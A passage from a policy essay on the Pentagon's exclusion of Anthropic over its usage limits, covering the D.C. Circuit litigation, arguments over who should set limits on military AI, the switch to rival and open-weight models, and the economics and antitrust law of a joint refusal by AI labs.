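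Henderson warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Her concern is realistic. OpenAI, for example, runs its own safety software on the models it supplies to the Department, and software that blocks a request denies a function just as training does. Under the majority's reading of the law, a secretary in a dispute with OpenAI could probably use it against that company too. The secretary would still have to find that exclusion was necessary and that no milder measure would work, but the court examined that finding so lightly in Anthropic's case that the requirement may not be much of a restraint.

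In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the technology trade association CCIA called the decision troubling and said it left contractors more uncertain. Some conservatives had already criticised the government's approach. After Lin's judgment, Calvert wrote in *Anthropic’s Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims* (2026), for the American Enterprise Institute, that officials had made flimsy allegations against a business and abused it on social media.

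On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also said the decision conflicted with Lin's judgment and with earlier cases. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, supports the company's reading of the statute. He argues that the majority relied on a dictionary, while the legislative history shows that Congress had different threats in mind.

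The petition still appeared to be pending on November 20, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would take the case. The full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Those are few cases to base a forecast on, but Henderson's dissent and the conflict with Lin give the other judges obvious reasons to reconsider. Until they do, or the Supreme Court intervenes, the second designation keeps Claude out of the Department's systems and its contractors' military work.

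### The case for letting the government decide

The two courts were interpreting statutes and did not have to decide who should set the limits on military AI. The government's supporters argue that this decision should rest with officials who are accountable to the public. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut the Department's budget or forbid a weapon, but the public has no vote on who runs Anthropic. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Department, "not a tech company".

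They also argue that a military needs equipment it can rely on. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". If five suppliers each banned different things, an officer might have to find out whose model was inside a system before knowing what it could do, and there may be no time for that in a battle.

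The argument from reliability is stronger against a model's own refusals than against contract clauses. A model that unexpectedly refuses an order could endanger soldiers, but a contract clause alone could not, because Anthropic had no way to stop an installed model from working. The Department might worry about a later lawsuit or about losing the next version, but its lawyers and buyers would have months to deal with either. Officials who think a supplier is unreliable can also buy from someone else, as Lin said.

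Supporters of Anthropic should take the point about accountability seriously, because companies whose limits they dislike have the same right to refuse. Elon Musk relied on much the same freedom when he denied Ukraine Starlink support for its attack near Sevastopol. A future AI supplier might refuse to help defend an ally, or change its rules whenever its owner changed his mind. Judge Kopf had a similar concern when he ruled against Fresenius Kabi in Nebraska.

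### The case for a supplier's right to refuse

A law that permits surveillance or autonomous weapons does not require any company to help with them, just as laws permitting executions did not require drug makers to supply prisons. Even Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

The national government, unlike a state's prison service, has a law for compelling suppliers, the Defense Production Act. If the military could not do without Claude, Hegseth could have issued an order under that law and defended it in court. Anthropic could then have argued that the law did not reach its terms. A designation pressures a company to give way without establishing that it had a duty to supply.

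The "all lawful uses" standard also offers less protection than it seems to, because the law has gaps, such as the one Amodei described that lets the government buy data without a warrant. One of the main limits on autonomous weapons is the Department's own directive, which a secretary can rewrite without asking Congress. The official who demands every lawful use can therefore help decide what is lawful. Much of the use would also be secret, so voters could not easily hold anyone responsible for it.

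Anthropic's two exceptions are not equally strong examples of what a supplier should decide. Its objection to autonomous weapons was mainly about technical reliability. In a January 15 email, Amodei told the Department that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail. A supplier can give such a warning without trying to command the army, just as an engineer can warn that a bridge can't carry tanks. But the Department could test Anthropic's claim, and the company should give way if the tests showed it was wrong.

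The ban on mass surveillance of Americans rests partly on a worry about errors, such as Claude collecting more than the user intended. But it mostly reflects a view about how much power a government should have over its citizens, and an AI lab has no special authority on that question. Anthropic therefore has a weaker claim to decide the matter, though it has as much right as any other company to refuse to take part.

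A company's limits are a poor substitute for legislation in either case. They cover only its own models, and the company could drop them under a new board or for a large enough contract. Congress could require a warrant for purchased data, or write the rule on human control of weapons into law, and every supplier and every secretary would have to comply. It could also amend section 4713 to require the government to show bad faith before excluding a supplier. The Department could still stop buying from a company whose terms it disliked, but it could no longer pressure the company to change them by threatening its business with other customers.

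## Replacing a lab that refuses: rival labs and open-weight models

The Department of War was already replacing Claude while judges considered whether it could punish Anthropic. Nobody disputed that the Department could do this, and it needed far less time than the states that ran out of execution drugs. On September 10, 2026, a little over six months after Hegseth's deadline passed, Emil Michael said that about 90 percent of the military's classified AI work had moved to other companies' models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). South Carolina's last execution drugs expired in 2013, and it didn't announce a new supply until ten years later.

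### The suppliers that said yes

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, accepted the Department's terms on February 23, the day before Hegseth met Amodei. It agreed to let the military use its Grok models in classified systems for "all lawful uses", according to *U.S. Dept. of War Dismisses Anthropic, Embraces OpenAI*. Hegseth therefore had one willing replacement when he gave his ultimatum. OpenAI became the second within hours of the deadline, on terms that included some limits.

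On May 1 the Department announced agreements with seven companies covering its classified networks. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and Reflection AI. SpaceX was included because it had taken over xAI in February.

Not all seven companies could replace Claude. Amazon Web Services and Microsoft were included mainly to host models, and Nvidia is best known for its chips. According to *Pentagon makes deals with AI companies to expand classified work*, a New York Times report carried by the Miami Herald, the contracts with the companies that build the models will determine how the military uses AI. The Department had effectively replaced one frontier lab with three: OpenAI, Google and xAI.

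The Department said all seven had accepted "any lawful use". But the contracts are secret, and people briefed on the talks told The New York Times that at least some companies had received safeguards on drones and surveillance similar to those Anthropic wanted. If so, the labs disagreed less about what the military should do with AI than about whether to accept the phrase "any lawful use". The exact wording could still matter a great deal, as it does in OpenAI's contract.

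### Seven months to switch

Officials knew they could not drop Claude immediately. Before the break, one told Axios that there would have to be "an orderly replacement". In mid-March Cameron Stanley, the Department's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to begin moving away from the Anthropic products that American forces were using in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

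At the start of May, intelligence analysts still depended on Claude, and the move to ChatGPT and Gemini had run into technical problems. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the Department was still testing replacements from OpenAI, Google and xAI in June. That month Michael said the move was about two-thirds complete, according to MeriTalk. Maven, the Palantir system that helps the military choose targets, switched well before September.

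According to Outlook Business, a government lawyer said the Department intended to finish by September 30. Michael said on September 10 that it was on track. The Air Force Research Laboratory gave its contractors only until September 1, according to TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026). The Department does not appear to have announced whether it met its September 30 target. Even if it did, the move took about a month longer than the six months Trump had first allowed.

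The percentages come from Michael, who had led the negotiations with Anthropic and wanted the switch to look easy. He did not say whether he was counting users, systems or tasks. The last tenth may have been the hardest to move, since organisations usually start with the simple cases.

Most of the delay probably came from the work of switching rather than the quality of the new models. Engineers had to disconnect Claude from each piece of software separately, and any replacement needed security approval before it could run on a classified network. One expert told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months. Staff also had to learn what kinds of mistakes a new model tends to make, since these differ between models. Smaller contractors moved faster. Within days of the ban, ten defence start-ups backed by the investment firm J2 Ventures had stopped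 using Claude for military work and begun to replace it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*.

There seems to be no public figure for what all this cost, and the evidence on lost capability is mostly anecdotal. Michael said that soldiers using Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. But another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. That official blamed the Department's GenAI.mil platform, which could not run AI agents or connect to an inbox, so the comparison reflects the platform more than the models on it.

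The government made less effort to do without Mythos, the Anthropic model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. In May, military and intelligence agencies were testing it while the Department moved its daily work elsewhere. Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment". A lab has the most leverage when no rival can match its model, but in AI such a lead may last only months.

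Michael also called it a mistake for the Pentagon to have relied on a single model, whoever made it. That lesson will weaken the next lab to refuse, because with several models already approved, the Pentagon can move work from one to another without repeating most of the delays of 2026. Idaho similarly built a firing squad chamber, whose use no drug company could block.

### Models without a supplier

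Reflection AI, one of the seven companies, makes open-weight models, which a government can run without the developer seeing its requests. Such a model is like the compounded pentobarbital used in executions, which no drug maker's contract covered.

The developer of an open-weight model can attach conditions to the download, but it can't close a user's account or withhold a shipment, and it usually can't find out who is using the model. It can train the model to refuse certain requests, but anyone who has the parameters can train it further until it stops refusing.

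Opponents have more chances to disrupt a state's purchases from a compounding pharmacy than a government's use of an open-weight model. Drugs expire, so the state has to go back to its pharmacy or find another, and each purchase is a chance for someone to expose the supplier. A government needs to download a model only once. It still needs a contractor to provide computers and integrate the model into military software, and that contractor could refuse, but many firms can do this work.

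A compounded drug may be weaker or less pure than the approved product, and an open-weight model usually lags behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind on average. The gap was still measured in months in late 2026, but the leading open models were Chinese, and the US military is unlikely to trust them with classified work. The best open model from a country the Department trusts is probably further behind.

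Using an open-weight model several months behind the best closed ones would make little difference to an analyst summarising reports. It would matter more in a cyberattack, where the side with the better model may find a flaw first. Open-weight models therefore limit what any refusal can achieve. Even if every closed lab refused, the government would lose only the most recent advances and could still use the open-weight models already released.

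Some licences restrict military use. Meta's rules for its Llama models prohibit it, but in November 2024 the company exempted American defence agencies and their contractors. A few days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built an intelligence tool on Llama. Meta said this broke its rules, but it could not take the model back. Many other open-weight models come with standard software licences, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, which allow military use. OpenAI, which supplies the Department only through the cloud, released two weaker models under Apache 2.0 in August 2025.

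### The odds that everyone refuses

A boycott can deny a government a product only if every capable supplier refuses to sell it. If each of n capable suppliers independently decides to sell with probability p, all of them refuse with probability (1 − p)^n.

| Chance that each supplier breaks ranks | Chance that all 4 labs refuse | Chance that all 25 drug makers refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 78% |
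| 5% | 81% | 28% |
| 20% | 41% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 6% | About 1 in 34 million |

If p is 5 percent, four labs are almost three times as likely as 25 drug makers to maintain a unanimous boycott. For an even chance of unanimity, p would have to be below 3 percent for the drug makers but could be nearly 16 percent for the labs. Based on the number of companies alone, a boycott should be much easier for the labs.

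All 25 approved drug makers declared their opposition to executions, and none seems to have openly gone back to supplying drugs for them. By contrast, three of the four AI labs that the Pentagon pressed to accept all lawful uses agreed.

The drug makers' boycott also didn't cover every possible supplier, because states did not need an approved maker and could ask compounding pharmacies. A boycott by respectable companies leaves out the suppliers that are hardest to persuade to join. If a state asks 300 compounding pharmacies and each has a 1 percent chance of agreeing to supply the drug, the chance that all of them refuse is about 5 percent. The thirty refusals in Alabama are consistent with this, since at 1 percent each, thirty pharmacies would all refuse about three times in four.

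### What a sale is worth

The formula treats p as fixed, but p depends on what a company gains by selling. A year's supply of pentobarbital for American executions was worth only about $93,000. Anthropic's military contract was worth up to $200 million (Michigan Public, *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic*, 2026), or about two thousand times as much. A rival lab could hope to win that work and later contracts.

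Refusing was also far more dangerous for a lab than for a drug maker. No state threatened a drug maker's sales to hospitals, whereas Anthropic estimated that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars. In October, seventeen former national security officials, including Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). They argued that the designation served as a warning to other AI companies. The designation can't explain why OpenAI and xAI agreed, because they did so before the formal finding, but it gives every lab a reason to hesitate before refusing in future.

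The formula also assumes that companies decide independently, which they don't. If all 25 drug makers copied one leader with a 5 percent chance of giving in, there would be a 95 percent chance that they all held out, instead of 28 percent, and a 5 percent chance that they all gave in together.

Among drug makers, each refusal made the next more likely. The last company selling a drug without restrictions would get all the execution business, which was worth almost nothing, and all the bad publicity. Mylan was in that position with rocuronium in 2014, and it added restrictions a year later.

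Labs face the opposite incentives. The last one willing to supply the military could win very large contracts. Once a rival has agreed, a lab that refuses gives up the money and denies the government only its own model. Hegseth made use of this when he told Amodei that his other suppliers had never raised such concerns. The New York Times reported that defence officials also hoped the May agreements would push Anthropic to drop its objections. Anthropic had not done so by October.

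### Could the labs refuse together?

A lab would find it easier to refuse if its rivals promised to do the same, but American competition law makes such a promise risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, which can include agreements not to supply a particular customer.

A joint boycott can be illegal even when the customer is a government. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers in Washington, D.C., who defended poor people at public expense had jointly stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees. They argued that better pay would give defendants better lawyers, but the Supreme Court held that the boycott was illegal.

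Labs could reply that they wanted limits on surveillance, not more money. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the Supreme Court protected a boycott of white merchants in Mississippi because its aim was racial equality. But those boycotters were mostly customers, not competing sellers. The Court had ruled in 1978 that engineers could not defend a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that it kept the public safe. A joint refusal by labs might survive in court, but their lawyers would probably advise against trying one, especially under an administration that had called one company's refusal a betrayal.

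Companies are legally safer if they decide separately. Each may generally choose its own customers and terms, and competitors may reach the same decision as long as they have not agreed to. The drug makers came close to unanimity this way, as Reprieve offered its model terms to one company after another. A similar group could draft clauses on surveillance and autonomous weapons and urge each lab to adopt them. It would have to avoid collecting promises that take effect only if the other labs sign too, because a court could treat those as an agreement. Unfortunately, labs most need that kind of promise, because going first is riskier for them than it was for a drug maker.

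Publishing the contracts would help labs negotiate safeguards. The Department wants every company to accept one standard, and only the Department knows what it has conceded to each. If Google and xAI published their terms, as OpenAI did with part of its own, a lab could ask for any safeguard a rival had already won. It would run less risk of losing the contract, because the military had already agreed to the same safeguard.

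Competitors may also lobby together for a law, because competition law generally does not apply to joint efforts to persuade Congress. A law requiring a warrant for purchased data would apply even when the government ran an open-weight model on its own computers, which labs could not prevent by refusing, even if they all did.
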